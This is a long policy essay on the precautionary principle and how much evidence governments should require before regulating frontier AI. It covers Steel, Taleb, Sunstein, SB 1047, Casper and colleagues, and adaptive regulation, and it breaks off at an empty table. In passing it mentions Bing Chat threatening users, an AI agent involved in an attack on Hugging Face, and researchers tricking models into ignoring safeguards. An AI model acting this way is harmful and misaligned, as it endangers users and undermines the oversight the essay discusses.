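*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule of this kind captures what people mean by precaution. It takes examples from navigation, where sailors use various precautionary practices that nobody could rank from weak to strong. That seems a fair point about ordinary language, though a regulator may still want a rule for when to base a decision on the worst case.

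Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) tries to keep the principle flexible without making it arbitrary. It starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty about a serious threat must not be a reason for inaction. Officials then write a specific rule that names a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution, and adjust the three to fit each other. Steel calls this proportionality. It requires the rule to be consistent, meaning that it must not also forbid the precaution it recommends, and efficient, meaning that officials choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

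Officials applying this to AI might start with a rule to stop anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. This rule fails the consistency test because stopping AI could also conceivably cause one, for instance by leaving people without a defence against some future disease. Steel advises setting the safety target first, then requiring only as much evidence as is needed to make the rule consistent. A rule that required a known mechanism and supporting test results might restrict a model that helps novices make weapons without also forbidding a six-month delay. If filters would meet the safety target, the efficiency test would then exclude a ban.

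Steel's method can't determine the safety target, which is a value judgement, and it works less well when both options have well-established dangers. Nuclear power and coal have both killed people, and a rule strict enough to restrict one may also restrict the other. Officials can then raise the level of harm that triggers the rule, but at some point they are comparing the two harms, as a cost-benefit analyst would.

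### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter principle that covers far fewer cases. It applies where there is a risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. In these cases, they would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action and demand near-certainty that it is safe.

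Part of their argument is about repetition. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin and society takes n such actions, the chance that ruin happens at some point is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 actions, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. A policy of accepting all such actions therefore looks unreasonable, even though each action looks reasonable by itself. This conclusion depends on the risk per action staying the same. If the first model of some kind had a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later model had half the chance of the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. Developers who learn from each model can therefore keep the total risk from building up in this way, provided they learn quickly enough and the dangers do not grow faster.

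Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so the harm is effectively infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can make up for. But prohibiting a technology may also have some tiny chance of ending in ruin, in which case both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are zero for practical purposes, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That answers worries about ordinary activities, but not about recent dangers such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, which have no such history. A regulator could drop the infinity and choose whichever option makes ruin least likely overall, but she would then need to compare probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

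They would apply the principle only when harm can spread through a whole system. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since engineers have studied its dangers and an accident has mostly local effects. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody could then separate them.

The case against genetically engineered crops is the weakest part of Taleb and colleagues' paper. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than foods from other crops. Taleb and colleagues had already argued, correctly, that a record without disasters says little about rare ones. But a gene's ability to spread is only the first step towards ruin, and they do not convincingly explain the later steps.

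The distinction between local and spreading harm is still useful. A model that runs only on its developer's computers resembles the reactor, and published weights resemble the gene. But the claim that publication risks ruin also requires a plausible account of what the copies could do.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so a principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm forbids them all. If a government bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal. If it tests new drugs for longer, it keeps some dangerous ones off the market but delays others that would have saved lives. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, particularly those of new technologies, and overlook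 others.

Sunstein's objection works against rules of the form "do nothing that might cause serious harm". It does not affect the Rio version, which only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, and the European Commission already requires officials to examine the costs of not acting. Maximin also gives an answer, because it always selects at least one option. The problem is that the payoff table gave prohibition a zero in both columns, which assumes that prohibition never causes harm. Suppose that a benign technology would have prevented a serious disease, so that the payoff from prohibiting it is −200. The worst case under prohibition is then −200, compared with −80 for staged use, and maximin selects staged use. Sunstein's argument is therefore a good reason to include the harm from prohibition in the table, but it does not prove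 that maximin gives no answer.

Taleb and colleagues reply to a cruder form of the objection, that anyone who took precaution seriously would never cross the road. When a pedestrian makes a fatal mistake, they argue, no one else dies and other people may become more careful, whereas a mistake that spreads through the whole system leaves nobody to learn from it. Sunstein accepts something similar in the same book, where he supports an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst dangers when nobody can assign probabilities to them. The remaining dispute is mostly about which dangers belong in that group.

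### How plausible must a threat be?

Neil Manson, another philosopher, raised a related problem in 2002. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, it is also enough to justify rejecting that precaution, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe that the precaution would cause. For example, a pause in AI development might lead to a trade dispute, and the dispute to a war. Manson compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager gives no guidance once someone imagines another god who punishes believers.

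Defenders mostly answer that a threat must be more than possible. Gardiner requires threats to be realistic, and the philosopher David Resnik requires them to be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments must support them, based for example on a known mechanism or a close precedent. The war in the example would not qualify without some evidence for each step.

The drawback of this answer is that a rule demanding a known mechanism would have let through chlorofluorocarbons, because nobody foresaw their danger to the ozone layer. The Commission's version has the same gap. It applies only once someone has identified a dangerous effect, so it deals with uncertainty but not with ignorance. Yet some defenders, including Stirling and his co-author David Gee, think the principle matters most in cases of ignorance.

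Officials can partly prepare for harms they cannot foresee by looking for properties that would make those harms hard to reverse. In 1990 the North Sea states agreed to act against substances that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things, even without evidence linking the emissions to any damage. Chlorofluorocarbons were not toxic in the usual sense, but they persist in the air for decades. Such a property may not justify a ban, but it can justify monitoring or a limit on how fast use grows. Publicly released AI model weights have a similar property, because nobody can recall them, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

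### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson made a more formal objection. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he set out to prove that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal ones and uses a deliberately weak version of the principle, which he thought every supporter would have to accept. Under this version, when two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and neither outcome's probability is negligible, people should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to be fatal.

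He adds three conditions. The two standard ones are that preferences must form a consistent ranking and that nobody should prefer an act that does no better than another whatever happens. The third is his own, which he calls the Archimedean condition. If a good nonfatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse nonfatal one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for the change.

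The conflict arises in a choice between two options. Option A has a 10% chance of a fatal outcome and otherwise brings large benefits. Option B makes small benefits more likely and large ones less likely. Suppose that lowering B's fatal risk to 5% exactly makes up for this, so that the two options are equally good by the Archimedean condition. If the difference between 10% and 5% is large enough to count, the precautionary principle implies that B is better than A, which contradicts their being equally good.

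Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's proof but rejects its premises. One premise, the Archimedean condition, is that benefits can always compensate for some increase in the risk of catastrophe. People who believe in the precautionary principle, as Peterson describes it, deny this, so the conflict between the principle and the condition is unsurprising. The proof also requires a complete list of outcomes, so it does not apply when some possible outcomes are unknown.

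Boyer-Kassem's third reply concerns Peterson's version of the principle, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Imagine a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. One method would kill the team in a single scenario with a 20% chance. The other would kill them in five different scenarios with about an 8% chance each, or 40% in total. Peterson's version compares 20% with 8% and recommends the second method, which is twice as dangerous. No supporter of precaution would accept this. (The percentages are added here for illustration.)

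These replies defeat the proof, but they do not establish that some version of the principle is coherent. Boyer-Kassem only conjectures that one is. Rejecting the Archimedean condition also creates a problem. Someone who holds that no benefit can compensate for a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe must explain how to choose when the benefit is preventing a different catastrophe. Both options then carry a risk of catastrophe, and refusing to trade benefits against that risk does not determine which to choose.

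### Late action and false alarms

Some of the disagreement is about how governments have handled past risks. A principle that pushes them to act earlier will probably help if they usually act too late, even if the principle is a little vague, but it will do harm if they often overreact to false alarms.

The European Environment Agency collected evidence for the first view in the 14 case studies of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) and added more in a second volume in 2013. In most of the cases, people gave warnings long before anyone acted. A British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. According to a Dutch estimate in the first volume, the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to a rare cancer was plausible but unproven,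 rather than in 1993.

For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and checked whether a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. Most cases did not qualify because the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, nobody had regulated it, or the real issue was a trade-off between two risks. They counted four false alarms: an expected US swine flu epidemic in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize.

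Steel reviewed alleged cases of excessive precaution and reached a similar conclusion. Often there had been no regulation, and where there was some, it was usually mild and easy to reverse. For example, the US government required a warning label for saccharin. He argues that this happens because the companies that profit from a product gain from delay and have money and information, while the people it may harm are often far away, not yet born or unaware of the danger.

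The 88 cases are alleged false alarms, not a sample of precautionary measures, so four out of 88 shows that critics had many bad examples but doesn't show how often precaution is mistaken. The "Late lessons" cases have the opposite problem, because the agency chose most of them knowing that the harm had occurred. Nobody has counted how often governments ignored a warning and no harm followed. Hansen and Tickner also set aside trade-offs between risks, which concern Sunstein most. The record supports the claim that long delays after credible warnings have been common and harmful. It is much weaker evidence of how many precautions would have been unnecessary if governments had acted on every credible warning.

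### Precautions that did harm

Even the short list of false alarms includes one precaution that injured people. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against swine flu, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, or roughly one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Taleb and colleagues warn against precautions like this, which add a new intervention instead of removing the source of a danger, although they do not think their principle applies to vaccination in general.

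After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors to prevent another accident and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that people then heated their homes less, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths caused by the accident. The comparison leaves out any second accident that the shutdown may have prevented, but such an accident would have had to be both likely and deadly to reverse the conclusion.

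There is even less evidence about the effects of a product that never reaches people. Scientists developed golden rice, a genetically modified variety, to prevent the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that its delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. Others blame the delay mainly on problems in breeding a variety that yields well, in which case regulation did much less harm. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024, citing the precautionary principle. Taleb and colleagues would rather give people vitamins in other ways, which is reasonable where such programmes reach everyone who needs them.

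Defenders add that restrictions can lead companies to invent safer products, as happened with substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons. This is possible only when someone can develop an alternative at a bearable cost.

How much forgone innovation matters also depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose a regulator faces 50 technologies with the payoffs in the table, and one of them, she doesn't know which, is harmful. Permitting all of them gains 49 × 100 − 1,000 = 3,900. Staged use gains 49 × 60 − 80 = 2,860, and prohibition gains nothing. A rule that prohibits each technology because of its own worst case therefore gives up 3,900, and even staged use loses more in benefits than it prevents in harm. But if the harmful technology would cause ruin instead of a loss of 1,000, permitting all 50 guarantees ruin, and the gains from the other 49 are worth nothing. Staged use would then be by far the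 best policy, as long as the harm appears while there is still time to stop.

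## How much evidence to require before restricting AI

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied something like precaution to AI. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Newsom agreed in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but insisted that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Few people in the debate reject either statement. The disagreement is about what a government should do while the evidence is thin, and about what counts as evidence.

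### The case for a high bar

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) published the best-known argument for demanding strong evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They hold that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because a major law written without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They point out that nobody has solid evidence for the compute thresholds in American and European rules. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk by comparing AI models with older tools such as search engines.

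They do not define "highly committal", but the phrase presumably covers rules that cost a lot or are hard to reverse. They are much more open to measures that produce information, such as a registry of capable models, tests for dangerous abilities and reports of real misuse. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. One official may think there is a 5% chance that some model will pass a given danger test by 2028, while another thinks the chance is 60%. The two officials can still agree now on what the government should do if a model passes, provided they agree on the test.

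Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored how people use a model. Such a law would hold a large model to strict standards even if it just suggests recipes, but might not cover a small one that helps to run a power station. He preferred rules for known risks, and had signed over a dozen of them in the previous 30 days.

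Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied in a statement that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The blogger thezvi argued that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. If that is right, it was less of a commitment than its critics assumed, although the shutdown requirement and a new state board to oversee developers went further than that. Transformer, a news site, pointed out that many people who called for evidence-based policy were already sceptical of catastrophic risks. Their demand for evidence implied leaving those risks unaddressed for now.

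Howell, who argued that risk management cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, would write rules for particular uses of AI instead of general ones. In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she advises governments to wait for more information and keep their regulatory tools ready. She cites the old rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of a car. Lawmakers feared speed because runaway horses had hurt people, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians then learned to watch the man instead of the car, and were unprepared once he was gone.

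Howell adds that companies have no interest in releasing harmful products, and that a Stanford centre counted only 123 AI incidents in 2023, very few given how much AI is used. Neither point is very convincing about the worst harms, which are too rare to show up in one year's count and would fall mostly on people outside the company. The story of the flag is more persuasive, but it supports rules that governments can easily drop at least as well as having no rules.

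### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have a deeper objection to acting on forecasts of catastrophe. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call estimates of the probability of disaster from advanced AI "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate them, a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). They have argued elsewhere that nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from theory either, so the published numbers are, in Knight's terms, only opinions.

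It would also take a very long time to find out who was right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one, compared with 98% if the true chance is 0.1% a year. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore barely distinguish a correct forecast from one that was wrong by a factor of ten. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of the numbers, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants strong evidence before acting, because governments are trying to prevent the catastrophes that would provide it.

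In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy that does not depend on such estimates. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they worry that defending against one imagined future makes another worse. For example, a government might allow only a few trusted companies to build powerful models, to keep the models from terrorists. If the real danger is that a few companies gain too much power, or that everyone depends on the same system, this policy increases it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and reject it in favour of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever AI turns out to do. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, incident reporting, and help for defenders, such as software developers,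 to adopt AI.

Many of these measures are worth having even if the fears about AI prove exaggerated. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can make biological weapons harder to build by checking customers' orders, whether or not the builder has a chatbot's advice. But defenders have to prepare before an attack, which is hard for those who are slow to install fixes. And a society cannot recover from the worst outcomes people fear, so resilience helps against these only if it prevents them.

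### Calls to stop or slow down

Other people want restrictions before anyone has proved harm. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

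The same institute's open letter of March 2023 had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement ties the end of its ban to what people learn, while a fixed pause can end before they have learned anything. The statement also does not restrict current products, so people would lose few of the benefits they already enjoy. However, the signatories did not specify who would measure the consensus or how broad it must be. Scientists may also need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe, and someone would then have to decide how close those systems may come.

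Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his argument on speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to the news agency ANI (2026), his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

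Embedded evaluators restrict nothing by themselves, so even someone who demands strong evidence before restricting AI could support them. An agreement to slow development would restrict AI companies without proof of harm, though less severely than a ban. It would also be harder to arrange, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law. Amodei's company, Anthropic, might benefit from rules that hold back its rivals, which is a reason to check his claims about the danger. But that incentive doesn't make his claims wrong, and slower development would also cost Anthropic sales.

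### Why the available evidence is lopsided

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that a government that acts only on the evidence it already has will systematically neglect some risks because of how that evidence is produced.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them.

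Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people, and developers can train it to stop. The subtler associations that remain after that training are harder to find. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly measured its general ability.

A record without disasters can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and this success made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. By the method used earlier for tests of AI models, nine flights without an accident are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, so the number of flights alone was not a good reason to feel safe.

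The remaining distortions come from who does the research and who pays for it. AI researchers are mostly men, mostly speak English and tend to be wealthy, and they may overlook harms that fall on other people. Fairness research, for example, usually concentrates on race and gender as Western countries understand them, and covers caste and India's 22 official languages less. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which paid for research and then argued that more was needed before governments acted. They also report that five of the seventeen researchers who called for a high bar for evidence had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. A later version said that several of them had unlisted affiliations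 but gave no details.

Readers should know about such interests, but an argument for requiring strong evidence is no weaker when someone with shares in an AI company makes it. Some distortions can also overstate the danger. Companies sometimes gain from making their models sound powerful, and journalists are more likely to report a chatbot that threatens someone than one that gives a correct answer. Donors who already believe in catastrophic risks fund some of the research on them. So it seems safer to conclude that the evidence is incomplete in predictable ways than that it always understates the danger.

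### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from rules that require companies to gather and record information.

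The earlier two-period example shows when this works. Adopting the technology at once was worth 4, and waiting was worth 8 times the probability that the truth emerged. If that probability is 30%, waiting is worth 2.4 and the regulator should adopt. If a reporting rule raises the probability to 60%, waiting is worth 4.8 and she should wait. The rule is then worth 0.8 to her, and she should impose it if it costs less than that. But if the rule raises the probability only from 10% to 40%, waiting is worth 3.2, so the rule doesn't change her decision to adopt and she gets nothing for the cost of the reports.

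They list 15 goals for governments, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| A public institution | A national or international institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and collects good practice |
| Documents from developers | Registration of leading models; intended uses and basic facts such as size; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
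| Use of the documents | Full versions for authorities and redacted ones for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

None of the goals requires officials to decide beforehand which risk matters most. Several require less than their names suggest. For instance, a developer would have to document whether it has a way to shut down its models, but would not have to build one. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals, while the UK and the US each fully met one, because each had an institute. None of the seven jurisdictions let courts compare companies' documents. California has since made large developers publish some of this information.

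The rules on documents would also correct a bad incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Ford lost a case about its Pinto car partly because of its own staff's documents. An engineer who notices a danger therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it. If every developer must assess and record risks, and a court can see that one company's assessment is much thinner than its competitors', the company takes a greater legal risk by leaving a danger out than by recording it.

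For the same reason, Casper and colleagues accept compute thresholds that determine only who must register a model, since a badly set threshold would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

### Costs, creep and unread reports

Howell calls the documentation that European and proposed American rules require a "massive overhead" that produces nothing useful, and warns that only the richest companies will be able to afford it. Casper and colleagues reply that such burdens are generally far lighter than those of substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. That answer works for large companies but not for small ones. Paperwork that costs $2 million adds 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. A threshold that exempts small developers is crude,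 but it removes most of this problem.

The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If a company must get an independent risk assessment before releasing a model, and few assessors are available, the process rule can delay the release as effectively as a pause would.

Another worry is that reporting requirements will grow into restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that information does not regulate anyone by itself. If stricter rules follow, it will be because lawmakers found the reports persuasive, and a democracy should not need to be protected from the information it collects. This is a good answer if the information is balanced, but incident reports record harms and leave out benefits. A lawmaker who reads about 500 cases of bad medical advice will not find the people a model correctly told to see a doctor in the same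 database. For balance, officials would also need to collect figures on total use and on benefits.

The most practical objection is that governments may not have the staff to read what they receive. An agency that received 20,000 incident reports a year and spent three hours on each would need about 35 full-time employees before it investigated any case in depth. Even a well-staffed company can miss what is in its own files. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody acted on it. Casper and colleagues put a public institute first on their list, probably rightly, because the other goals depend on someone being able to use the results. Publishing the documents also helps, since journalists, academics and competitors can read what officials have no time for.

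### The California Report

After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state on AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). One of its lead writers was also the first author of the article that had called for a high bar.

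They argue that policy can rest on simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as on observed harm. As an example, they write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They neither support nor oppose any particular law, and summarise their approach as "trust but verify".

The main historical cases all concern early warnings. Researchers had documented computer crimes and weak security by 1976, when the internet was still a small government project. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it disabled or slowed 5–10% of them within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to change. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1998 they settled with American states for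 an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. Oil companies received a report in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's scientists later predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

People remember the tobacco and oil cases, like those in the "Late lessons" studies, because the harm was real, so these cases cannot show how often early warnings are mistaken. Bommasani and colleagues also say that they don't assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. But in both cases the companies had the relevant evidence, and officials could have acted sooner if an independent body had been able to see it. This supports disclosure and outside checks, but it does little to show whether a government should have banned anything at the time.

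The success stories in the California Report involve firmer rules. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them, yet by an official estimate seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year. But seat belts do not interfere with driving, and engineers knew what kind of accident they were for. Few proposed restrictions on AI would interfere so little with its use or are so well understood.

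### Outside evaluation and incident reports

Two of the California Report's recommendations would produce evidence that companies would not produce on their own. The first is evaluation by people whom the developer does not pay. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs, and they bring a wider range of backgrounds. But many companies' terms of service prohibit the methods they need, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and researchers who use them risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection that good-faith testers of computer security already have. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and would combine it with rules on warning developers before publishing a flaw, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

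Incident reporting is one of the few tools that work when officials cannot predict what will cause harm, at least for harms that start small. They can define an incident by its result, such as an injury or a financial loss, whatever the cause. American aviation has a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that regulates them.

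Incident reporting systems in other fields also have weaknesses. Doctors often do not report bad reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. If the definition of an incident is too broad, trivial reports hide the important ones. The US system for reporting cyberattacks is expected to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits will far exceed this. They advise governments to start with a short list of serious harms that developers must report, let users report voluntarily, and widen the list as officials learn what they are missing.

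### Where the disagreement remains

Most of these people would accept more disclosure, legal protection for outside researchers, incident reports and stronger defences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of these measures as ways to build resilience, Casper and colleagues as process regulation, and the seventeen researchers as preparation for later policy. Howell is the clearest exception, because she doubts that the reports are worth their cost. The measures would not satisfy people who want superintelligence banned, but they would help determine whether those people's conditions had been met.

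Another disagreement is over how much a test result proves. Within nine months of the veto, the California Report cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Someone who accepts predictions would see that as a reason to require safeguards. Someone who wants evidence of an effect on what people can do would point to Hong and colleagues' trial, in which access to AI did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. The two results are compatible, because they measure different steps towards making a weapon and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

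They also disagree about whether small harms will come before large ones. If small harms come first, a government can wait for incident reports before acting, and resilience will limit the damage in the meantime. If the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, or if a developer has already published the model's weights, a government that requires strong evidence will act too late.

A warning must also come early enough for governments to act on it. Suppose the warning is that AI can do tasks that take people a working day, and serious harm becomes possible once it can do tasks that take a working month, about 20 times as long. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, officials have about 30 months to act. If it doubles every four months, they have about 17. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, so a government that started drafting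 only after the warning could miss both deadlines. Officials would be in time either way if they had already prepared a rule that could take effect within six months and agreed which result would trigger it.

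## Regulation designed to be revised

A government that has drafted a rule in advance and agreed what will trigger it has part of an adaptive rule. To complete it, the government must decide what officials will monitor, what starts a review, who may change the rule, by what deadline, and what happens if nobody acts.

American air pollution regulation has all of these features. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants, monitors the air and collects research on health. Congress requires the agency to review each limit every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence, and the head of the agency then decides whether to change the limit. If the agency misses the deadline, the old limit stays in force, but people can sue, and courts have ordered several overdue reviews.

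The default outcome if lawmakers do not act by a review deadline deserves as much attention as the deadline itself. If the old rule stays in force, its supporters can keep it by stalling, whereas if it expires unless lawmakers renew it, stalling helps its opponents.

### Adaptive management and planned adaptation

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Officials usually predicted the effects of a dam or a forestry plan only once, before approving it. Holling thought people understood ecosystems too poorly for this, and wanted managers to treat their decisions as experiments.

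In March 1996, for example, American officials released a week-long flood from Glen Canyon Dam to see whether it would rebuild the sandbars downstream in the Grand Canyon. The sandbars grew, but many soon eroded, and scientists found that much of the sand had come from older bars. Managers now try to time floods to follow storms that wash in fresh sand. They learned this because they had measured the sandbars before and after the flood and could try again.

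In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for something similar in American regulation. They count a programme as "planned adaptation" only if officials commit in advance to reviewing a rule and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified: air pollution limits, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition standards and animal nutrition standards.

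McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because no rule had changed in substance. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases officials changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff did not know of anyone using the studies to adjust a rule.

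The survey was informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. The true rate may be lower, since the list included only initiatives that people had described as attempts at revision.

In all five successful programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, used to belong to the same department as the aviation regulator. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's recommendations. The board has since made over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

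Scheduled reviews also give people a reason to do research. Few funders will pay to study whether a rule was right once it seems permanent. Congress paid for extra research on airborne particles, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the coming reviews. The EPA moved from limiting all suspended particles to limiting those under 10 micrometres, and then those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease.

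### Robust decision making

A review corrects a rule after it has started to fail. Robust decision making, which Lempert and his RAND colleagues developed for deep uncertainty, looks for the failures beforehand. Analysts usually agree on assumptions and then ask which policy is best. With this method, they start from a policy and ask which assumptions would make it fail:

1. They choose a policy and a measure of success, and list the uncertain quantities with a wide range for each.
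2. They use a computer model to work out how the policy performs in many combinations of those quantities, often thousands.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They change the policy to deal with those failures, test it again, and compare the costs of the different versions.

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI can do some dangerous task, and will act when it sees a warning sign. It does not know whether the length of the tasks AI can do will double every 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12 months, or whether AI will be able to do the dangerous task one, two, three, four or five doublings after the warning. There are therefore 25 possible futures, and in each the time available to put the safeguard in place is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings.

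| Policy | Futures in which the safeguard is in time | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
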